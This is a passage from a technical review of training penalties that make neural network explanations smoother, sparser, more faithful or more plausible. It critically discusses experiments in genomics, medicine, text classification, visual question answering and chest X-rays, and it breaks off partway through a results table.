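The weight $W_{i,j}$ is the strength of the link between genes i and j in a biological database, and $\bar\phi_i$ is the average size of gene i's attribution across the dataset. The penalty therefore encourages the network to give related genes similar importance. Erion and colleagues used it to predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, and it was more accurate than any other method they tried. With a randomised graph of gene links, the network did no better than without a penalty, which is good evidence that the biological knowledge caused the gain.

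The penalised network's most important genes also matched more known biological pathways. This is weaker evidence of better explanations, because a penalty that spreads importance among related genes would tend to produce such matches anyway. Erion and colleagues describe the result as expected.

For medical records, they wanted the model to depend on few features. Their sparsity penalty uses the Gini coefficient G, a standard measure of inequality:

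$$\Omega_{\text{sparse}} = -\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j|}{p\sum_{i}\bar\phi_i} = -2G$$

With p = 4 features, G is 0 when all are equally important and 0.75 when one has all the importance. The test was to predict ten-year survival from 35 medical features, using only 100 patients for training and 100 for validation, and was repeated with 200 random selections of patients. The penalised networks were sparser and more accurate than networks with older sparsity penalties. A model that uses fewer features needs fewer laboratory tests and gives a doctor less to read, although nobody tested whether doctors understood it better.

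Smoothness and sparsity can conflict. Four equal, non-zero attributions in a row are perfectly smooth but not sparse, and setting all but one to zero makes them sparse but creates abrupt differences between neighbours. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide which penalty suits the task.

### DNA motifs as an outside check

Genomics is a better test of such penalties because biologists already know many of the patterns a good explanation should reveal. Proteins called transcription factors regulate genes by binding to DNA at short recurring patterns, or motifs, typically 6 to 20 letters long. A network can learn to predict binding from a sequence of about 1,000 letters, but its attributions often vary erratically from letter to letter and change when training starts from different random parameters.

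Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, penalise the flicker. A Fourier transform rewrites the row of attributions as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Rapid changes between letters appear as high frequencies, and blocks as long as a motif appear mainly as lower ones. The penalty is

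$$L_p = 1 - \sum_i w_i\,\hat m_i$$

where $\hat m_i$ is the share of the total wave magnitude at frequency i. The weight $w_i$ is 1 up to a cut-off and falls gradually above it. The cut-off reflects the assumption that no motif is shorter than six or seven letters. The penalty doesn't depend on how many motifs a sequence contains or where they are, so nobody has to mark them.

Tseng and colleagues applied the penalty to input gradients but evaluated the networks with DeepSHAP, an attribution method the penalty did not act on. They compared the DeepSHAP attributions with binding sites that separate laboratory experiments had located to within about ten letters. They also used simulated sequences in which they had planted the motifs.

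| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution on binding sites of three stem-cell proteins | 68.9% | 78.7% |
| Attribution on binding sites in leukaemia cells | 23.6% | 29.8% |
| Attribution on planted motifs in simulated sequences | 21.8% | 65.9% |

The figures for the real binding sites come from networks that predict signal strength at every letter. With the penalty, a motif-finding program run on the attributions also recovered two known motifs of the protein Nanog that it had otherwise missed. This is more convincing than a smoother heatmap, because biologists train such networks largely to find motifs.

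For networks that give only a yes-or-no answer, test accuracy also rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on the four datasets, but these figures compare the best of 30 training runs with and without the penalty.

Some yes-or-no networks did slightly worse on one measure of how precisely their attributions picked out binding sites. For the leukaemia cells, the score fell from 0.235 to 0.229. Tseng and colleagues found secondary motifs outside these sites and argue that the networks were right to use them. This is reasonable, but it means that even well-understood biology does not determine a single correct explanation.

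They also compared the Fourier penalty with weight decay and with two of Erion and colleagues' priors. The score below measures how well high attributions identify the regions where the protein SPI1 binds.

| Training | Score for locating binding regions |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.595 |
| Weight decay | 0.585 |
| Smoothness prior, tuned for prediction | 0.601 |
| Sparsity prior, tuned for prediction | 0.597 |
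| Fourier prior | 0.616 |

Weight decay improved predictions more than the Fourier prior did, but it made the attributions worse than using no penalty. The smoothness and sparsity priors matched the Fourier prior's score when their weights were higher, but predictions were then worse. Tseng and colleagues explain that the smoothness prior penalises every edge between a motif and its surroundings, which encourages the network to use fewer motifs. The sparsity prior's penalty is lowest when a single letter has all the importance.

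In another simulation, the letters G and C were slightly more common in sequences that bind the protein, which gave the network a shortcut. The penalised network gave these letters less attribution outside the motifs. However, the test compared attributions but did not check whether changing these letters changed the network's output. *Position* (2026) argues that research on genomic models in general must move beyond anecdotal evaluation of interpretability methods.

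### ExpO and its surrogate fidelity penalty

A smooth explanation may still describe the model badly. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, propose a method called ExpO that penalises a poor match between the network and a simple local explanation. If g is the linear function that LIME or a similar method fits to the network f near the input x, surrogate fidelity is the size of its error:

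$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\big]$$

Here $N_x$ is a distribution of points around x, and a lower value means a better match. Since LIME is too slow for training, ExpO fits its own linear function. At each training input, the algorithm does the following:

1. It samples m nearby points by adding random noise to the input.
2. It computes the network's outputs at those points.
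3. It finds the linear function that fits the outputs with the smallest squared error.
4. It adds the remaining mean squared error to the loss, multiplied by a penalty weight.

Every step is differentiable, so the optimiser can adjust the network until a linear function fits it better. The fit requires at least as many points as features, and the computation it takes grows with the cube of the number of features. A version that takes less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

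ExpO also has a stability version. An explanation is more stable the less it changes between nearby inputs, but Plumb and colleagues use a simpler penalty. It averages $(f(x') - f(x))^2$ over nearby points, which penalises any change in the output. An invented example with one feature shows how much the two penalties differ if the linear function may include a constant.

| Network | Outputs at −1, 0 and 1 | Fidelity penalty at 0 | Stability penalty at 0 |
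|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped | 1, 0, 1 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Steep straight line | −10, 0, 10 | 0 | 66.7 |

The stability penalty is an ordinary smoothness penalty, whereas the fidelity penalty allows a steep response as long as it is linear. On handwritten digits, the stability penalty reduced the instability score from 6.94 to 0.0008 while accuracy stayed at 99%, but the only evidence that the explanations improved is that the heatmaps looked clearer.

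Plumb and colleagues tested the fidelity version on seven regression tasks, with 20 training runs each. The table omits one task on which the relationship was almost exactly linear.

| Dataset | Prediction error, without → with ExpO | Error of LIME's explanation, without → with ExpO |
|---|---|---|
| autompgs | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 |
| communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 |
| housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 |
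| music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 |
| winequality-red | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 |
| MSD (release year of songs) | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 |

Training with ExpO changed prediction error little, and on MSD, the largest dataset, error fell by a statistically significant amount. The explanations fitted the networks much better on new data. MAPLE, an explanation method that chooses its own neighbourhoods, also had lower errors. On hospital records, accuracy in predicting death was 83.4% with ExpO and 83.0% without it, and LIME's error fell by about 70%.

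### The ExpO user study

Plumb and colleagues then tested whether better surrogate fidelity helped people. They recruited 60 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks. Each participant saw the predicted price of a house and had to bring it into a target range by changing the house's features. Each step changed one feature by a fixed amount, and the participant then saw the new price and a new explanation.

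Participants saw two networks side by side in random order, one trained with ExpO and one without, both starting from the same house. The interface hid the feature names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about house prices. It showed only how much each change should raise the price according to the explanation. Each participant completed five rounds.

A few rounds took hundreds of steps, probably because people clicked at random. Plumb and colleagues removed anyone with a round in the longest 1%, which left 54 participants.

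| | Ordinary network | ExpO network | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach the target | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
| Participants who found its explanations more useful | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Participants who said it better matched their expectations | 11 | 26 | 17 |

All three differences were statistically significant. A simple program that chose its steps from the explanations also finished sooner with the ExpO network, so the advantage did not depend on the participants' habits. Some people preferred the ordinary network because its unexpected jumps in price occasionally landed in the target range.

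The study shows that people could predict and control the ExpO network better, but not that they understood why it valued a house as it did. They were not given the feature names, so they could not judge whether its reasons were sensible. The study also covers only one dataset and one pair of networks, and nobody worked without explanations for comparison. Plumb and colleagues warn that local explanations can artificially inflate people's trust, and that ExpO does not address this.

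### Tree regularisation

A linear explanation describes a network only near one input. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) aim for simulatability, which means that a person can follow the whole calculation from input to prediction. A small decision tree is simulatable because it reaches each prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Their method, tree regularisation, penalises a network according to the size of the tree needed to imitate it.

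The procedure trains a decision tree to reproduce the network's predictions, then calculates the average number of questions needed per example, called the average path length. If 90% of patients need one question and 10% need five, the average path length is 1.4. Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to the tree's total size because penalising total size would penalise a tree for having many questions that apply to only a few unusual patients.

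Fitting a tree is not differentiable, so Wu and colleagues train a small second network to estimate the tree's path length from the main network's parameters. The optimiser differentiates this estimate. They train the second network on parameter settings that arose during the main network's training and some random settings, each paired with its true path length.

They tested the method on hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, records of 53,236 patients with HIV, and speech recordings. When the trees were small, the tree-regularised networks ranked cases better than networks with standard weight penalties. On the sepsis task, their AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher at average path lengths of 2 to 10. The networks also did better than decision trees trained directly on the data.

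However, the higher AUC is the network's, and the readable tree does not always agree with the network. The two gave the same prediction on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the outcome. For death in hospital, they agreed on 81%, so a doctor who followed the tree would reach a different answer from the network's for about one patient in five.

A sepsis specialist who looked at the trees said they helped him decide whether to trust the network. The questions in the tree for mechanical ventilation all concerned breathing, which he found sensible. The tree for death in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the records. These comments are useful evidence that a tree can expose a strange rule, but Wu and colleagues did not measure whether doctors could predict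 the network's outputs or catch its mistakes. They also count a path of up to 25 questions as small enough to follow by hand, but that seems like too many for a busy ward.

Sometimes no small tree can imitate an accurate network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) lets experts divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and non-surgical intensive-care patients, and uses a separate tree for each. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) uses a related penalty that draws a network towards a separate interpretable model of cancer survival.

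### Rewarding agreement between explanation methods

Different attribution methods often rank the same features differently, so a user has to decide which ranking to believe. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train the network so that two methods agree:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{pred}} - \lambda\big(\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big)$$

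$E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two attributions for an input, p is the correlation between their scores, and s is the correlation between their rankings. The setting μ determines how much each correlation counts. The published formula has a plus sign before the correlations, which would reward disagreement if taken literally.

During training, the penalty acted on plain gradients and integrated gradients. On a dataset of Californian house prices, these two methods ranked 87% of feature pairs in the same order after ordinary training and 96% with the penalty. Agreement also rose from 56% to 79% between LIME and SmoothGrad, which the penalty did not act on. On electricity data, the penalty reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

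Methods could agree because they had all become uninformative. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often an explanation ranked one of them among the five most important features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened for 9.1% of inputs with the penalty and 11.8% without it, so the explanations still distinguished useful features from noise. The test can't rule out a shared error about a shortcut, because a shortcut, unlike random numbers, predicts the label in the training data.

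The penalty also made the networks more linear. Gradients and integrated gradients match more closely when the slope is the same everywhere, so increasing linearity is an easy way for the optimiser to lower the loss. Linearity doesn't fully explain the improved agreement, though, because weight decay made networks similarly linear but barely improved agreement.

Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between explanation methods does not in itself make a model more interpretable. Its main benefit is that the choice of method matters less. They did not test whether people made better judgements with these networks.

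### Counterfactual training

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the prediction, rather than scoring features. A rejected loan applicant might be told, "If you had €5,000 less debt, the model would have approved your loan." A computer can find such a change by starting from the applicant's data and repeatedly adjusting the values to raise the probability of approval, with a penalty on large changes. The result may be a combination of values that no real borrower has.

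Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, call a counterfactual plausible if it resembles real members of the target class. This differs from plausibility in the sense of what people find convincing. Their method generates counterfactuals throughout training and penalises the network when it finds them more typical of the target class than real examples:

$$\text{div} = \mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+, y^+) - \mathcal{E}_\theta(x', y^+), \qquad \mathcal{E}_\theta(x, y) = -M_\theta(x)[y]$$

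The network's raw score for class y is $M_\theta(x)[y]$, x⁺ is a real example of the target class y⁺, and x′ is a counterfactual. If the approval score is 2 for a real successful borrower and 5 for a counterfactual, the penalty is −2 + 5 = 3. Training raises the real borrower's score and lowers the counterfactual's, so the search needs more realistic changes to reach approval. Another term keeps the scores from growing without limit.

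The full loss also reuses unfinished counterfactuals. Early in the search, the input has changed only slightly and should usually keep its original label, so the network is trained to give it that label. This is a form of adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes designed to mislead it. Users can also mark a feature such as age as unchangeable. The search then keeps it fixed, and the penalty excludes any implausibility that results.

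Altmeyer and colleagues measure implausibility in two ways. The first, IP, is the average distance from a counterfactual to the real members of the target class. IP can mislead when a class has separate clusters. If half the members lie at 0 on some feature and half at 10, a counterfactual at 5, where there are no real members, has the same average distance as one at 0. The second, IP*, compares the whole distribution of counterfactuals with that of real examples.

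| Dataset | Reduction in IP | Reduction in IP* | Reduction in cost with protected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.2% (n.s.) | 34% | 4% (n.s.) |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 44% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | −18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 66% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6% | −70% (n.s.) | −35% |

"n.s." means not statistically significant, and a negative number means an increase. Cost is the size of the change needed to alter the prediction. On four synthetic datasets, the reduction in IP ranged from none to 59%.

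These results count only searches that succeeded. The success rate fell from 99% to 68% on the census data and from 100% to 72% on credit card default. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from harder cases dropping out of the average. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would succeed more often, and that the method is meant to remove counterfactuals that are easy to reach but unrealistic.

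In tests that don't depend on any explanation, the networks resisted adversarial changes much better than ordinary networks did. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same on all but one dataset. Adversarial training alone also made counterfactuals more plausible on most of the real tabular datasets, so reduced sensitivity to small changes accounts for part of the benefit. No loan applicants or other users took part in the experiments.

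### Whether simpler models are easier to understand

Wu and colleagues give the main argument for counting a simpler model as a real gain. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network simple, so any short explanation fitted afterwards must leave out much of what the network computes. Many different networks predict about equally well, and a penalty can select one that a short explanation describes accurately. The penalty then improves the network as well as its heatmap. Simpler behaviour across a region of inputs also helps a user judge whether one patient's explanation applies to a similar patient.

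These methods seem to do more than smooth the function, since weight decay did not improve surrogate fidelity in Plumb and colleagues' experiments and made attributions worse in Tseng and colleagues'. But most of the measures that the methods improved closely resemble the penalty minimised in training, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The main exceptions are the known motifs and the user study.

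The first objection to these penalties is that a model can be simple and wrong. Suppose a classifier of film reviews uses only the word "Tuesday". A linear function describes it exactly, a tree with one question imitates it, and its attributions are as sparse as possible, so penalties that favour these properties would not discourage it. A reader could at least see the fault at once, but someone would have to look and then correct the model by other means.

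An explanation that is simple in terms of input features may also mean little to a person when those features are pixels or the internal values of a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that without labelled concepts, nothing in training leads a model to organise its internal representations around categories people recognise.

Different kinds of simplicity can also conflict. Plumb and colleagues point out that LIME has difficulty explaining small decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps, whereas a linear function changes steadily. A linear function of 50 features is easy for LIME to explain but may need a very large tree. Tree regularisation and ExpO can therefore favour different networks for the same task. Neither path length nor surrogate fidelity shows which network a doctor would understand better.

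## Effects on accuracy, and whether the annotations cause them

An explanation penalty discourages a model from using some of the available evidence. If that evidence predicts the label, accuracy should fall on data similar to the training data.

Suppose a task has two equally common labels. In the training data, a shortcut agrees with the correct label 95% of the time and the real feature agrees 85% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the shortcut is right in 77% of cases, so the most accurate model follows the shortcut and ignores the real feature. A penalty that works perfectly would instead produce a model that follows the real feature.

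| Test data | Follows the shortcut | Follows the real feature | Guesses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Shortcut random | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Shortcut reversed | 5% | 85% | 50% |

Giving up the shortcut lowers accuracy by 10 points on in-distribution data and raises it by 35 when the shortcut becomes random. On a mixture of the two, the penalty improves overall accuracy if the shortcut is random in more than 22% of cases. In-distribution accuracy does not fall if the real feature is good enough on its own, as the digit was in Decoy MNIST.

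In the bottom row, where the correlation is reversed in the test data, a model that has learned nothing scores 45 points higher than one that has learned the shortcut. Anything that makes training less effective can therefore raise the score on such data, even if the model never learns the real feature.

### When a correct constraint should help

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, derive an upper limit on the error of a model that has to satisfy a constraint on its explanations. They assume n labelled examples and k examples for which someone has specified acceptable explanations. Among the models whose average explanation penalty on those k examples is at most τ, training selects the one with the lowest training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new data satisfies

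$$\text{err}(h) \;\le\; \text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon_k}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_\tau$ is the set of models whose expected penalty over all data is at most τ, and $h^*_\tau$ is the most accurate model in that set. The Rademacher complexity $R_n$ measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels on n examples. A larger set can fit more noise, so a low training error is weaker evidence that the selected model is good. The margin $\varepsilon_k$ accounts for having checked only k explanations.

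A constraint leaves fewer models to choose from, which lowers the second term, $R_n$, but it may exclude the most accurate ones, which raises the first term. In the example above, the first term would rise from 5% to 15%, and more data would not lower it. The constraint would then reduce error on in-distribution data only if it removed more than 10 percentage points of error caused by fitting noise.

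Pukdee and colleagues calculate how large the saving in labelled examples can be for linear models. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the model's gradient must lie within an angle τ of a known correct one, the usual upper bound on $R_n$ is multiplied by a factor that depends on τ and the number of features. With 100 features and an angle of about 11 degrees, the factor is 0.21. Since the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, having 22 times as many labelled examples would reduce it by the same amount.

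The saving matters most when labels are scarce, and their experiments show the same pattern. For YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, they took approximate gradients from simple rules written by experts, such as one that treats "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. In most settings, their training method, which also learns from unlabelled text, was more accurate than both ordinary training and training with a plain penalty. In a synthetic task with a two-layer network, learning from unlabelled data without explanations did as well as their method once there were enough labels.

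The theorem assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data. It therefore explains why a correct explanation can replace some labels, but not why a penalty helps when a shortcut changes.

### Three ways to set the balance

The usual method fixes the penalty weight λ before training. This is simple, but a given λ does not correspond to any particular level of explanation quality, and the same value can affect two networks very differently.

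A hard bound states the requirement directly:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le \tau$$

An engineer can set a bound τ on the penalty, requiring, for instance, that at most 10% of the attribution falls outside the object. The optimiser usually raises the penalty's weight λ while the penalty exceeds τ and lowers λ afterwards. If τ is too small, there may be no accurate model that satisfies the bound. Pukdee and colleagues add that for neural networks, minimising a weighted sum of the loss and the penalty does not in general solve the bounded problem.

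The remaining option is to train many models with different penalty weights and keep the best compromises, called the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both accuracy and plausibility and better on one. Suppose three models have accuracies of 90%, 89% and 88%, and plausibility scores of 60, 75 and 70. The third is off the frontier because the second beats it on both measures. The choice between the first two depends on how much accuracy someone would give up for a more plausible explanation. Rao and colleagues used this method to compare their penalties on photographs.

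### The price of plausibility in text classifiers

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, mapped such frontiers for text. Their contrastive rationale loss does not compute an attribution. It compares the model's scores for the correct label when the input is the rationale alone and when it is a random selection of words from the same text:

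$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{\exp\, g(\dot x_i)_{y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp\, g(\tilde x_{i,j})_{y_i}}$$

$g(\cdot)_{y_i}$ is the model's raw score for the correct label, $\dot x_i$ is the rationale, and the m texts in the denominator are the rationale and the random selections. If the rationale in "Superb film, seen Tuesday" is "superb", which alone scores 2 for "positive", and the only random selection, "seen Tuesday", scores 0, the loss is 0.13. If both scored the same, it would be 0.69. The loss does not use an explanation method, so the model cannot lower it by exploiting a weakness in one.

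In the main experiment, Resck and colleagues trained 30 versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, using different weights. The task was to separate hate speech from normal posts. They measured plausibility by how well LIME's scores ranked the rationale words above the others, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ordinary model was 84.8% accurate. The version with the most plausible explanations scored 1.1 points higher on plausibility and 0.8 points lower on accuracy. About half of the explanations were already perfect, and plausibility rose by 3.3 points among the rest.

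The table shows the changes for five combinations of data and model. Resck and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher values are better for both faithfulness measures.

| Data and model | Accuracy (points) | Plausibility (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Hate speech, BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
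| Hate speech, word-frequency model | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Tweets, DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

For the language models, small gains in plausibility came with a small drop in accuracy or none. These results are probably somewhat too favourable, because Resck and colleagues picked each version by eye from plots of its test results. They also trained only the final classification layer of these models, so the loss could change how the model weighted its existing features but not the features themselves.

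The paper claims that its method preserves faithfulness, but the evidence is mixed. Sufficiency depends on the model's prediction from the highest-scoring words alone. The new loss trains the model to be confident on short fragments, so this score would probably improve even if the explanations were no more accurate. Comprehensiveness, which depends on the prediction when those words are removed, mostly fell. In a direct comparison on hate speech, the method's explanations were slightly more plausible than those of a BERT model trained with a penalty on attention (73.0 against 72.0), but their comprehensiveness was clearly lower (0.40 against 0.53).

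The selected DistilBERT model gained 0.5 points of accuracy on HatEval, a separate collection of hateful tweets, but lost 0.8 points on the original data. Another version gained 1.3 points on HatEval but lost 3.6 on the original data. This is the same trade-off as in the opening example, although the gains here are much smaller.

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, used an older kind of text network, which reads words in sequence and has a single layer of attention. They compared three penalties on the attention weights:

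- Human supervision brings the weights closer to words that annotators highlighted.
- A heuristic target puts weight mainly on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up 73% of the highlighted words in e-SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs.
- An entropy penalty, $-\sum_i \alpha_i \log_L \alpha_i$ for a text of L words, needs no target. It is 1 when all words have equal weight and 0 when one word has all of it.

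Human supervision and the entropy penalty both made attention more plausible on all three datasets, so some of the improvement did not require human annotations. On restaurant reviews, the heuristic gave more plausible attention than human supervision did, but it also used human input because it weighted words by how often annotators had highlighted them.

Classification performance mostly fell little, if at all, with two exceptions. Human supervision reduced performance on e-SNLI, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the unusual instructions its annotators received. The entropy penalty was sensitive to its weight. At λ = 0.06, the F1 score on e-SNLI fell from 0.815 to about 0.793, and in one example nearly all the attention went to the words "with" and "rug". Network depth mattered more than any of the penalties. Adding layers below the attention improved classification and made attention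 less plausible, regardless of the penalty.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) looked for gains on shifted test data with the language model BigBird. For sentiment, they trained it on short film reviews (SST) and tested it on Amazon and Yelp reviews and on long film reviews. They also trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. They combined three attribution methods with six measures of distance. The table shows accuracy for the reviews and F1 for the sentence pairs, averaged over three training runs.

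| Penalty | SST (same data) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (same data) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, ranking loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
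| Separate explainer network, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

The five models' accuracies are within half a point of one another on SST but span more than 21 points on long film reviews, so in-distribution accuracy alone does not show which penalty helps most and which does the most harm. The ranking loss gave the best result on MNLI but did worse than no penalty on long film reviews, so a penalty that works for one task may fail on another. The unpenalised model's accuracy on long film reviews varied by several points between runs, which makes the 5.7-point gain in the second row less certain.

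Kamp and colleagues also found that the results depended on the model. The gain on unfamiliar debate topics appeared only in BERT. Across all tasks, 83% of BERT's average improvements were consistent between training runs, compared with 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo.

Some of Joshi and colleagues' results raise doubts about what the highlighted rationales contribute. Replacing them with a general list of sentiment words worked about as well. Accuracy on long film reviews was 92.4% with rationales on a randomly chosen 5% of the training reviews, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with 100%. If the model were steadily learning from the rationales which words matter, adding more of them should not make it less accurate than training without any.

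They also timed annotators. Highlighting the reasons for a known label took 110 seconds per review, and labelling a new review took 141 seconds. They estimated that 30 minutes of highlighting improved accuracy about as much as 24 hours of labelling. But 30 minutes is enough for only 16 rationales, in a training set of 1,000 reviews, while 24 hours is enough for 615 new labels. Sixteen examples seem too few to teach a model which words carry sentiment. The extra loss term may help for reasons that have little to do with what the annotators marked. Comparing real rationales with random ones would test this.

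### Random cues in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran that comparison on models that answer questions about photographs. Such models often guess from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this by using different answer frequencies in the training and test questions. For example, the more common answer to yes-or-no questions is "no" in training and "yes" in the test.

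Two penalties had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points. Both use an answer's sensitivity to a region of the image, defined as the sum of the gradients of the answer's probability with respect to that region's features. HINT, in its original form, ranks the regions by sensitivity and by human attention maps, and penalises pairs of regions that the two rankings order differently. Self-critical reasoning (SCR) penalises the model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. It also penalises wrong answers that are more sensitive than the correct one to the most influential region.

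Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with useless cues. For the irrelevant cues, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so the regions people had ignored became the important ones. For the random cues, they drew a score between 0 and 1 for each region, either once or afresh on every pass through the data. They also invented a penalty that uses no cues:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

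BCE is binary cross-entropy, P contains the model's scores for all possible answers, and A contains the correct scores. The second term is smallest when every score is zero, so it penalises confident answers whether they are right or wrong. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. VQAv2 is the ordinary version of the dataset, in which answer frequencies stay the same.

| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
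|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random cues (fixed) | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random cues (fixed) | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Zero-score penalty on 1% of questions | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

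The choice of cues, human or useless, made no statistically significant difference to test accuracy, but every variant differed significantly from the unpenalised model. Redrawing the random cues on every pass gave 48.1% for HINT and 49.2% for SCR, so the cues did not even need to mark the same wrong regions throughout training. The models trained on human cues and on useless ones were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

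Nearly all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on these was 41.1% without a penalty, 65.2% with HINT and human cues, and 66.9% with HINT and fixed random cues. The unpenalised model did worse than chance because it had learned to answer "no", as in the bottom row of the opening example. On questions with numerical answers, many of which require finding and counting objects, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalties acted as regularisers, making the model fit its training data less closely and so weakening its tendency to answer "no".

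The human cues had some effect on the explanations. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human attention was 0.01 without a penalty, 0.05 with HINT and fixed random cues, and 0.10 with HINT and human cues. But even with human cues, the most influential region was outside the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. The experiment shows that the accuracy gain, which people had taken as evidence of better visual reasoning, did not require it. It does not show that relying on the right region is useless, because these models rarely did so.

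### Chest X-rays and expert masks

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) asked whether the models that generalise best also have the best heatmaps. They built three tasks in which a shortcut predicts the label in the training data, but its relationship to the label is reversed in the validation and test data.

In the synthetic task, the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two, and the position of a small box revealed the answer. The second task was to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. The third task was to recognise pneumonia, with the same reversal between X-rays taken from the front and those taken from the back. For pneumonia, the masks were boxes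 drawn by radiologists. For the heart task, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections visibly differed.

Besides ordinary training, Viviano and colleagues tried five methods. One was Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty. GradMask also penalises gradients outside the mask, but uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff shuffles the background pixels in a copy of the image, and penalises the distance between the network's internal activations for the copy and the original. The adversarial method trains a second network to distinguish the two sets of activations, and trains the classifier to make them hard to distinguish. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled copies.

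On the synthetic task, ordinary training led to an AUC near 0, as expected when the shortcut reverses. All five methods reduced the network's dependence on the box, although the two gradient penalties were unstable and never performed as well as the best methods. Networks with better heatmaps were also more accurate. The results on the X-rays were different. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the mask and the highest-scoring pixels, divided by the total area they cover. Viviano and colleagues computed the pixel scores with integrated gradients, which none of the methods penalised.

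| Training | Heart: AUC, reversed | Heart: overlap | Heart: AUC, no shortcut | Pneumonia: AUC, reversed | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
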